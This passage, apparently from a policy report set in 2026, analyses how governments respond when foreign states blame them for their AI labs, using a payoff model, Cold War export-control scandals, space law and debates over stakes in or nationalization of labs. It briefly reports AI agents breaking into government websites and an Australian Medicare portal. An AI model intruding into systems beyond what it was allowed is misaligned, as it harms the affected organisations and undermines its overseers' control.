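Berman and Lake's findings may not apply well to great powers. A local proxy often depends on its principal for money or protection, but the United States and China do not depend on each other in that way. Each would also resent being treated as the other's agent. The point about domestic politics seems more likely to apply. For example, a threat to a politically important export industry might influence an American president more than a larger loss that few voters notice.

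### A model of the host government's choice

If these accounts are right, a host government will consider what the AI project is worth, what it would cost to restrain the lab, and how likely each reaction is to bring punishment. A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. All of its numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose the project is worth 100 units to the host government. The accusing state applies strict responsibility and threatens a penalty of 150 units, which includes any damage to the project. Each reaction then yields the value of the project, minus what the government gives up to carry it out, minus the expected penalty (its size multiplied by its probability).

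Regulating the firm lowers the government's payoff by 30, mostly because the work goes more slowly. Even with regulation, there is a 10% chance that the firm breaks the limit and the accusing state imposes the penalty of 150. The government's payoff from regulating is therefore 100 − 30 − (0.10 × 150) = 55.

Hiding the project reduces the government's payoff by only 10, but the accusing state imposes a larger penalty of 200 if it discovers the deception. If the chance of detection is *p*, hiding yields 90 − 200*p*, which is more than 55 when *p* is below 17.5%.

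A government that disowns or defends the firm loses nothing unless the accusing state imposes the penalty. Either reaction has a payoff of 100 − 150*p*, where *p* is now the chance of the penalty, which is better than regulating when *p* is below 30%. A government that disowns the firm hopes to lower *p* by being believed, while one that defends it hopes to do so by making the accusing state fear retaliation.

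Taking over the lab lowers the government's payoff by 25, but closer control cuts the chance of a punished violation to 2%, which would leave a payoff of 72. However, the accusing state may regard a state-run lab as a weapons project and impose the penalty for that reason alone. If the chance of this is *p*, the payoff from takeover is 72 − 150*p*, which is better than regulating when *p* is below about 11%.

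Now suppose the accusing state adopts a due diligence standard, which excuses a government that regulated its firm carefully. Regulating then yields 70, because the host no longer expects to lose 15 units to penalties. The other reactions yield the same as before, so they are better than regulating in fewer cases. The standard doesn't excuse a host that takes over its firm, because a firm working under the host's direction is acting for the host.

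Alternatively, the accusing state could keep strict responsibility and double both penalties, to 300 and 400. The table compares the results.

| | Strict responsibility | Due diligence | Strict responsibility, penalties doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield from regulating | 55 | 70 | 40 |
| Hiding beats regulating if the chance of detection is below | 17.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Disowning or defending beats regulating if the chance of the penalty is below | 30% | 20% | 20% |
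| Takeover beats regulating if the chance of punishment as a weapons project is below | 11.3% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

A host government might expect a 15% chance of detection if it hides the project, a 40% chance of the penalty if it disowns the firm, and a 20% chance of being punished for a weapons project if it takes over. Under the original rule, it would hide the project, because hiding yields 60 units and regulating yields 55. Either rule change would lead it to regulate instead, but it would end up with 70 units under due diligence and only 40 under doubled penalties.

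Due diligence makes regulating more attractive, while doubling the penalties makes every reaction less attractive, especially those likely to bring punishment. Doubling the penalties also requires a threat twice as large, which the host may not believe if carrying it out could start a war.

Due diligence has a drawback besides the need to judge the host's precautions. The firm still has a 10% chance of breaking the limit, and the accusing state has agreed not to punish the host if that happens.

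Larger penalties have diminishing returns under strict responsibility. The host faces a 10% chance of the penalty even if it regulates, so disowning the firm remains the better choice whenever it carries a lower chance, however severe the penalty. Under due diligence, a large enough penalty can make regulating the better choice even when disowning the firm carries only a small chance of punishment.

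If the penalty rises above 700 under strict responsibility, regulating gives the host a negative payoff. A host that has no better way to avoid punishment should then abandon the project. An accusing state that wants to prevent superintelligence might prefer this to a well-regulated project.

The same calculation can represent a weak host government. Suppose it cannot enforce its own rules, so regulating still leaves a 40% chance of a violation that is punished. Regulating now yields only 10 units. Hiding is better than regulating if the chance of detection is below 40%, and disowning is better if the chance of the penalty is below 60%. However large the penalty, disowning remains better than regulating if the chance of the penalty is below 40%. This may help explain why Israeli bombing did so little to change the behavior of weak governments.

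A strong government can be in the same position if it distrusts the accusing state, so a lack of assurance can do as much harm as a lack of capacity. If the government sees a 30% chance of being punished even though its firm has complied, on top of the 10% chance of being punished for a violation, regulating yields only 10, as before.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes fixed chances of detection and punishment, although the accusing state can spend more on spying if it suspects a secret project. In the model, defending a firm harms the government only if the accusing state imposes the penalty, but a government that has promised to retaliate may then have to fight a trade war or a military one. The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker. In practice, the officials who choose may gain politically from the project while other people bear most of the penalty.

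The most important omission may be the project's danger to the host. Suppose an unregulated project has a 10% chance of doing 300 units of damage at home, and regulation reduces that chance to 3%. The expected damage is 30 units without regulation and 9 with it. Assume also that a hidden or disowned project goes unregulated. After we subtract the expected damage from the original yields, regulating yields 46. Hiding yields more only when the chance of detection is below 7%, and disowning only when the chance of the penalty is below 16%. Both thresholds are lower than those produced by either change of rule.

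With these numbers, convincing a government that its own labs endanger it would do more to encourage regulation than doubling the threat against it. But iDNES.cz reports that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control, and that he says its development cannot be slowed.

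## When does a government respond by regulating its firms more strictly?

Governments have tightened rules for their own companies under foreign pressure before. In two well-documented cases from the last years of the Cold War, the United States complained that companies in allied countries had helped its adversaries acquire weapons technology.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (Cocom) to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. Each member then had to enforce the rules through its own laws.

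The rules covered advanced milling machines, which can cut propellers smooth enough to make a submarine quieter. In 1981 a Soviet trade organization with links to the KGB arranged to buy four of them for $17.4 million from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that both companies got their governments' approval by understating what the equipment could do. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983 for $10.7 million.

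Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) both promoted and licensed exports. When a source in Moscow told MITI about the sales, the ministry "simply took the company denials at face value", according to The Christian Science Monitor.

The affair became public in 1987, and American pressure grew quickly. On July 1, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Others wanted to ban the companies' products. Almendron's *The Return of Export Controls* notes that some politicians suggested acting against the Japanese government for failing to enforce its own laws. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone called the sale "a grave act of treachery" toward both America and the Japanese people. The Los Angeles Times' *The Toshiba Affair* (1987) pointed out that he said this only hours before his trade minister left for Washington.

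Japan then changed its law. A Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, which left the Cocom controls without a clear legal basis. MITI kept enforcing them anyway, and exporters rarely objected. According to a Nomos Corporation study of Japan's export controls, written nearly three years after the affair, the 1987 amendments allowed restrictions for reasons of international security. They also made attempted violations punishable and raised both the maximum prison sentence and the time limit for prosecution from three years to five. Some of the machines were already running in Leningrad by December 1983, so the old time limit for prosecuting those exports would have expired before the public heard of them.

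The Norwegian government promised a new export control law, and the authorities closed Kongsberg's trading company. Police charged three Kongsberg officials. But they also found that officials at the Ministry of Trade had destroyed important documents about the sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. King's College London reports that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to dig deeper. A government that owns a firm may be better able to restrain it, but it also has more to lose from an honest investigation.

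The Reagan administration wanted to hold the allied governments responsible without punishing the companies. In a statement of September 18, 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), it argued that the real problem was weak national controls and that "responsibility rests with allied governments" to fix them. This position resembles a due diligence standard. The administration welcomed the Japanese and Norwegian reforms and opposed the sanctions that Congress was considering.

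Congress imposed sanctions anyway. An early proposal, the Garn amendment, would have cut off all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, as a Pentagon official told Multinational Monitor (1987). The version negotiators agreed on in 1988 was narrower for Toshiba. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred the US government from buying the parent company's products for the same period. Japan's prime minister, through his spokesman, called this "very deplorable" (Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*). The reforms may have helped soften the sanctions but did not prevent them. A host government that changes its laws to satisfy a foreign president therefore cannot be sure of satisfying the foreign legislature.

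### The Imhausen affair

In the second case, Libya built a factory at Rabta in the 1980s that the United States said was for making chemical weapons and Libya said was for making medicines. Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, helped build it.

The West German government had received warnings for years. In April 1980, its foreign intelligence service reported that Libya was developing a chemical weapons plant with the help of unnamed East and West German experts. This account comes from a chronology in the Congressional Record's *WARNINGS OF WEST GERMAN INVOLVEMENT IN LIBYA'S POISON GAS COMPLEX* (1989), condensed from the government's own report to parliament.

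When the United States made its allegations public, the West German government at first responded with what The Christian Science Monitor's *`Weapons of Ill Repute'* called "snappish denials". It began to tighten its rules before it stopped denying the allegations. On January 10, 1989, it said it had ordered several firms to end their current deals with Libya. The cabinet agreed to tighten export controls and planned prison sentences of up to five years for violations. Yet the government had repeatedly said it knew of no West German help with the plant, the Los Angeles Times' *W. Germans Tighten Export Controls, Plan Penalties* (1989) reported.

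This happened while nearly every country was meeting in Paris to reaffirm the ban on using chemical weapons. The conference probably made denial more embarrassing, though the available accounts do not show that it caused the decision.

Bonn soon acknowledged "indications" that the Americans were right, and then confirmed the German role. Finance Minister Gerhard Stoltenberg defended the earlier inaction, saying the first intelligence reports were too vague to justify legal measures (Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*). Another concern was that a public investigation of Imhausen would compromise intelligence sources. Both reasons could easily recur with AI, because a government may learn what a lab is doing from sources it cannot reveal in court.

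Police arrested the company's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, in May 1989, and the US State Department welcomed the arrest. He pleaded guilty in June 1990 to breaking export law and evading taxes, and received a five-year sentence. He still maintained that the plant was for pharmaceuticals. According to JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*, he was reportedly conducting "business as usual" from his cell. Courts sentenced three more people in 1991, when 12 further cases were pending.

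American pressure was one cause of the new export rules. Nowack and Zagaris (1989) wrote in *Update on German Export Control Legislation* that concern among the public and legislators in both countries had also accelerated them. The affair involved Belgium too, since shipments had passed through Antwerp. Belgium also issued new export controls, according to the proceedings of a Brussels conference on the subject, republished by The Trench (2018).

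In both affairs, the host government had private warnings for a long time but changed course only after the accusation became public. Public scandals are a biased sample for judging whether public pressure works better than private warnings, because when a private warning succeeds, the government stops the sale and nobody hears about it.

### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

States can also accept responsibility for their firms before anything goes wrong. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. It requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of the companies' activities there.

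Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which proposed in the early 1960s that only states should be allowed to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for private business. It allowed companies to operate in space as long as a government was responsible for them. An accuser does not have to show that the government directed the company, although the general law of state responsibility usually requires this.

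The Liability Convention of 1972 added rules on compensation. A state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by a space object that it launches or that someone else launches from its territory, even if nobody was careless. It must pay for damage in space only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

Neither treaty specifies how governments should supervise companies, and most countries had no reason to decide until companies wanted to launch something. In 1982 a Texas company launched the Conestoga rocket after seeking approval from several federal agencies, none of which was in charge of private launches. Two years later, the Commercial Space Launch Act put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing them. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 created a licensing system expressly to meet the country's international obligations.

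These systems also pass some of the government's risk on to the companies. British law requires operators to indemnify the government against claims, though the government can now cap the amount, and American launch companies must carry insurance. In the earlier hypothetical example, a government under strict responsibility declined to spend 8 units on precautions that would save it only 6. If a license makes the company pay for those precautions, the government saves 6 units without spending 8, so it has a reason to require them unless it cares about the company's costs as much as its own.

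Licensing has not prevented every violation. In January 2018 the American startup Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared they would be too hard to track. The US government found out only after the satellites were in orbit, but it still enforced the rule against a domestic company, which later agreed to pay $900,000.

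A rule for AI equivalent to Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would have made the United States answerable for OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal without Australia having to prove American carelessness. But it would be much harder to negotiate now than Article VI was in 1967, when few private companies operated in space and none could lobby with the resources of a modern AI lab. Supervision would also be harder, because rocket launches are rare and visible to other countries, whereas a lab can train a model or run thousands of agents inside an ordinary-looking data center.

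The United States and the Soviet Union accepted responsibility for their private companies under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty while competing to reach the Moon, which shows that rivals can do so in the middle of a race. However, their governments ran the Moon programs themselves, so supervising companies did not slow either program. Supervising frontier labs could directly slow the American AI effort.

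### American rules in December 2026

The United States has no comparable licensing system for frontier AI. Its main federal measure is the White House accord of September 29, signed by Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed that an outside auditor would assess the controls and that a committee of each company's board would oversee the arrangement.

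The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways, which is what Australia complained about. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The accord's text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

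The deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees were set on December 3, when administration officials met the companies. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House said only that each company "will aim to" hold a board review by that date.

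Most binding rules have come from state laws, such as Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 53. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but argues that this transparency is no longer enough.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. A foreign government asking for stricter rules would therefore be asking the administration to reverse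 its policy.

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The act would give the government clear authority to meet a foreign demand in the gravest cases, but a breach like Australia's would presumably fall well short of that standard.

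The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reporting and risk transparency. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let states keep stronger laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

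The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November may be keener to regulate, but they will probably need Trump's consent. They hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, while overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law is unlikely to win that much support at today's level of concern, though he expects narrower measures to attract large majorities.

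### The labs ask for binding rules

On November 30, within hours of each other, leaders of several labs called for government limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, and government authority to block training or releases. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before going further.

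Amodei wants a law because he considers it "the only way to ensure universal compliance". A lab that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors, whereas a law would slow its American competitors too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies could afford to comply with the rules but startups could not. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports both views and notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

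Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what Amodei's essay proposes. He says the company had supported only one federal bill, which included none of those proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. But Anthropic has made some sacrifices without a law requiring them, such as delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

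If the labs' stated support for regulation is sincere, regulating them should be politically easier than the model of the host government's choice assumed, because a president would be less likely to face united opposition from the industry. Their support would do less to reduce the strategic disadvantage, because a law that binds every American company would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

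### Domestic motives and foreign pressure

Almost all the visible pressure for American rules is domestic. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters described AI and data centers as a major or even crucial influence on their vote in the congressional elections. Some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills or jobs rather than dangerous models. Lawmakers promoting AI bills cited the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company. Some foreign influence came on November 30, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But the call was an invitation to cooperate, not a complaint against the United States.

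Foreign pressure mattered much more in the 1980s, but the host governments already had their own reasons to restrict the sales, as each distrusted the country that was buying. Norway's envoy to Washington said the sales had done "very, very severe" damage to his own country's security, because quieter Soviet submarines would be harder to follow along its coast. Japan belonged to Cocom and relied on American military protection. West Germany did not want Libya to have chemical weapons.

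A Chinese demand that the United States restrain OpenAI would differ from the older cases because the US government would be limiting a domestic industry it regards as a source of national strength, at the request of its main rival in that industry. Any president who agreed would also be accused of giving in to Beijing. The older cases are a better guide to an ally's complaints about something the host government also fears, such as agents that break into computer systems or a lab that lets terrorists get help with a biological weapon.

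Stopping the conduct in the 1980s also cost Japan little. Toshiba Machine's two sales brought in $28.1 million. The Japanese government responded by banning the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost it over $100 million, or 12% of its exports. That loss hurt the company but was trivial for Japan as a whole. Slowing every American frontier lab by a few months could cost far more.

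### Would a government in a race regulate only on paper?

A government that fears falling behind in AI can satisfy a foreign accuser by passing a strict-looking law and enforcing it weakly, so that the complaints stop while its firms carry on as before. This may work because the accusing state can read the law but may not be able to tell how often inspectors visit the firms.

The Japanese case gives this objection some support. MITI had failed to stop the sales, and after the reform it was supposed to consult the Foreign Ministry. But The Christian Science Monitor reported that in practice MITI kept its authority over exports and the security agencies had a limited role. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine just $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, although the offenses came before the tougher penalties.

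On the other hand, Japan spent money on enforcement. MITI increased its staff for export licensing and strategic trade from 40 to 103 in about a year, while government hiring was strictly limited. It also told exporters to write internal compliance programs. By about 1990 nearly 2,200 companies had written them, and MITI had approved nearly 700. The Nomos Corporation concluded that Japan seemed committed to a far more rigorous system than before, but its figures measure effort, not how many illegal exports the new system stopped.

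West Germany's record is also mixed. The New York Times' *Poison Gas Laws* (1990), an opinion article, argued a year after the affair that the country's export laws still had loopholes. Investigators later found that German companies had supplied ingredients for Iraq's chemical weapons (Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*). This is weaker evidence against the reform than it may seem, because companies that shipped before 1989 were exploiting the old rules. The prosecutions also had real consequences, since a company's former head went to prison.

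Cocom's members also made strict enforcement easier to accept by controlling fewer products. In January 1988 they agreed to tighten their rules and shorten the list of controlled products, dropping some ordinary personal computers. American and allied officials hoped the tougher enforcement would dissuade Congress from imposing sanctions, according to Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. A government might similarly be more willing to enforce a rule on a few of the largest training runs than one covering the whole AI industry.

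So both reforms were more than show, but neither government believed it was in a race for survival. They were competing for exports, and even that had been enough to make MITI believe Toshiba Machine. The objection is therefore stronger for AI than these cases suggest, particularly if the accuser is also the rival.

The objection applies more strongly to the White House accord than to either reform, because no law backs the accord, even on paper. The accord sets no penalty for a lab that misses the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, so the government would have to use some other power against the lab or accept the delay.

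## When would a government take over its AI labs?

A government that doubts whether its labs will obey its rules can take control of them instead, without buying or seizing a company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of measures, and argues that the important questions are who holds a model, who can use it and who decides on its release. Another state that blames the government for its labs would ask whether the government could now stop a project.

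### Degrees of takeover

A passive stake gives the government shares in a lab but no say in running it. In 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its shares, without a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in a lab would not let the government stop a project, and might make it less willing to try, because it would have a financial reason to help the lab grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

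That incentive is probably weak, though. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If a forced pause cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose $14 billion, or about 0.2% of its annual spending. The government's Intel stake has already fallen by more than that, from as much as $61 billion to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

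A controlling stake carries enough votes to choose the directors, who can replace the executives or cancel a training run. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for publicly held nonvoting shares, which would give the state no control however many it owned. It also mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is threatened. The US government acquired a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share covering large training runs would let the government stop a project while owning almost none of the lab, if the lab told it about the run.

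Under compulsory direction, the lab stays private but the state tells it what to produce or whom to supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make American companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make developers share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. But the act is designed to make companies supply things, so it would be more useful to a government that wanted a model for its military than to one that wanted to halt training. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei has proposed a legal power to block training or releases, which would let the government stop a project without owning or running the lab.

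Custody means the government holds a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. The government could then decide who uses the model, guard it against theft, and shut it down. But the lab's researchers would still know how to train another one. To stop them, the government would also have to control their chips.

Under full nationalization, the state owns the lab, employs its staff, and can end any project. In the United States this would probably take an act of Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even to keep them running during the Korean War. The government would also have to compensate the owners, which could cost more than a trillion dollars for OpenAI alone. It could not stop researchers from resigning and joining another company.

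A government may not restrain a company it owns, as Norway showed with Kongsberg. It can also influence a company without owning it. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the White House was instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, although it held no stake in Nvidia.

### The American debate

The debate over ownership in 2026 has mostly been about who should profit from AI. In early June, Trump said he would look into a "partnership with the American public" that would give people a share of AI companies. Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary report in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* that Altman suggested government stakes to the administration in early 2025. They also describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would make the top AI companies hand over 50% of their stock to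 a public fund, on the grounds that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge.

In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Asked in an interview on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs but said of taking stakes in them, "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. None of these proposals involves blame from other countries, which Trump spoke of as competitors. "We're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning," he said in the interview, published by TIME (2026).

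Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that investors may abandon the two companies even though many people rely on their products. (Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They say frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and closely resemble one another, while open-source and Chinese rivals give similar models away. If investors do abandon the companies, they argue, the government should turn the companies' research into national labs and run their data centers like public utilities.

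Foreign countries matter to this argument only because Chinese competition lowers prices. A rival country might welcome the plan more than any other form of takeover, because the public labs would limit their training runs and give up the goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence. But the rival would have to believe that the government would keep these commitments once it controlled the labs. The plan's condition also seems far from being met, since OpenAI was seeking its $1.4 trillion valuation a month after the article appeared.

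In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues from danger instead of money, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He objects that a bill backed by Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He wants to protect Americans who could lose their jobs, freedom or lives, and does not appeal to any foreign complaint. But a rival country that accepted his description of AI would conclude that nationalization had given the US government a weapon of mass destruction.

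Adam Thierer rejects outright government ownership of AI companies and "soft" nationalization through stakes or profit sharing. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that markets would stagnate. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. He is concerned about national competitiveness, but not about other countries holding the US government responsible for its AI firms. If he is right that government control slows innovation, a state that fears American superintelligence has a reason to want the US government to take over its labs. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under military direction in about three years, suggests that a government can also speed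 up work it considers urgent.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government with stakes in companies is like a referee with a personal interest in the teams. He was worried about unfair competition at home, but an accusing state would have a similar worry, because it would be relying on the host government to penalize a company whose losses that government shared.

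The government's response to American victims also suggests that foreign complaints are unlikely to cause a takeover. In 2026, AI agents broke into US government websites, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. In response, Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told Anthropic to help the affected organizations and considered requiring incident reports. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he tells developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible". A milder complaint from Canberra is unlikely to make the government want to own the labs, since intrusions into its own systems did not.

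### What might trigger a takeover in Washington or Beijing?

The Cairo Review expects the US government to increase its control over AI labs in stages. The government would first demand information about models and computing clusters, then require permission for some training runs and releases, and then draw the labs into classified work with secure facilities and guaranteed access to chips and power. It would seriously consider nationalization only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

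The US government has already begun gathering information. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but rejected licensing. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the article interprets as contingency planning.

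The article lists four possible triggers for tighter control:

- a model reaches a widely recognized threshold, for instance in cyber operations or biology
- regulators learn too late about a major training run or deployment
- the military comes to depend on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Only the last has to involve another country, and it concerns what a rival has achieved, not what it complains about.

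A government is more likely to take over a lab that refuses to help its military than one that offends a foreign country. The US military's dependence on private models has already caused a conflict. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected. The dispute was over whether a supplier could veto uses that the government considered lawful.

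The Chinese government already has many ways to direct private labs without owning them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can review a company's cybersecurity, require it to register its models, allocate computing power, place government orders or give informal instructions. A small shareholding can also give the state a formal role. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government's stake in Intel is about ten times as large but doesn't include the right to appoint a director.

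With these tools, the Chinese government could probably stop a domestic project more easily than the American government could. But China has reasons not to nationalize its labs, which depend on talented researchers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalized lab could lose its best people and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the role of private companies in the Chinese economy.

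The article disputes the view, often held by American analysts, that Chinese labs are effectively nationalized. It says there is no evidence that these labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency (NSA). This comparison may be unfair to the United States, because China would be less likely to let such evidence become public.

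Beijing might take stronger measures if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious security or political incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. It might also do so if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, it would probably start by tightening licensing and giving labs direct instructions.

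Foreign pressure could have more influence in Beijing than in Washington, even if Beijing accepts no blame. The article lists sanctions that threaten China's access to computing power among the possible reasons for stronger measures. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad could have a similar but smaller effect. Chinese labs that lose access to foreign data centers will need more computing power at home, where the state helps decide who gets it. The accusing state would then have strengthened Beijing's control over the labs without persuading it to restrain them.

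### The Wagner Group

Russia's takeover of the Wagner Group is a historical test of whether foreign blame leads a government to take control of a company. Wagner was a private military company that fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries. For years the Russian government denied that it was behind the group. In 2020, for example, President Vladimir Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the state or receive money from it.

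Foreign governments did not believe the denials. The European Union imposed sanctions on Wagner in December 2021, and the United States designated it a transnational criminal organization in January 2023. Neither measure led Moscow to take over Wagner. The state was instead relying on the group more heavily, particularly in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut.

Russia's takeover of Wagner came out of a domestic struggle. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had been publicly attacking the defense ministry for months. On June 10, 2023, the ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have put Wagner under its command. Prigozhin refused, and on June 23 he began a mutiny. His men seized a military headquarters in Rostov and advanced toward Moscow. Three days after the mutiny ended, Putin said that the state had fully financed Wagner, paying its fighters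 about 86 billion rubles (roughly $1 billion) in a year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August. The ministry then absorbed much of Wagner, and the ministry's new Africa Corps took over many of Wagner's African operations.

Russia's defence ministry had tried to take control of Wagner before the mutiny. The mutiny was partly a response to that attempt, and it led to the full takeover, but both steps had domestic causes. Putin's admission that the state had paid Wagner also came when it was useful at home, because it let him portray the mutineers as ungrateful. It probably did him little harm abroad, where governments already held Russia responsible.

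Wagner is only partly comparable to an AI lab. It had tanks and could threaten the government directly, and Russia had used it to do things it wanted to deny. A lab that refused a government order would more likely go to court. Still, the Russian state took over a private organization that it depended on and could no longer command, which resembles the situation that The Cairo Review expects to provoke Beijing. One case cannot show that foreign pressure never leads to a takeover, but years of such pressure had no visible effect in this case.

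### The takeover dilemma

A takeover can give an accusing state some of what it wants. The host government gains firmer control over the lab, so the accuser no longer has to worry that the company will ignore the government's promises. The accuser can negotiate with, inspect and threaten the body that runs the project.

However, a host government that takes over a lab loses some or all of the defense that a private company acted on its own, depending on how it takes control. The International Law Commission's commentary on its articles on state responsibility treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about a particular act. A government could therefore own most of a lab without becoming responsible for everything the lab did.

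| Degree of takeover | Could the state stop a project? | Would the lab's acts become the state's own in law? |
|---|---|---|
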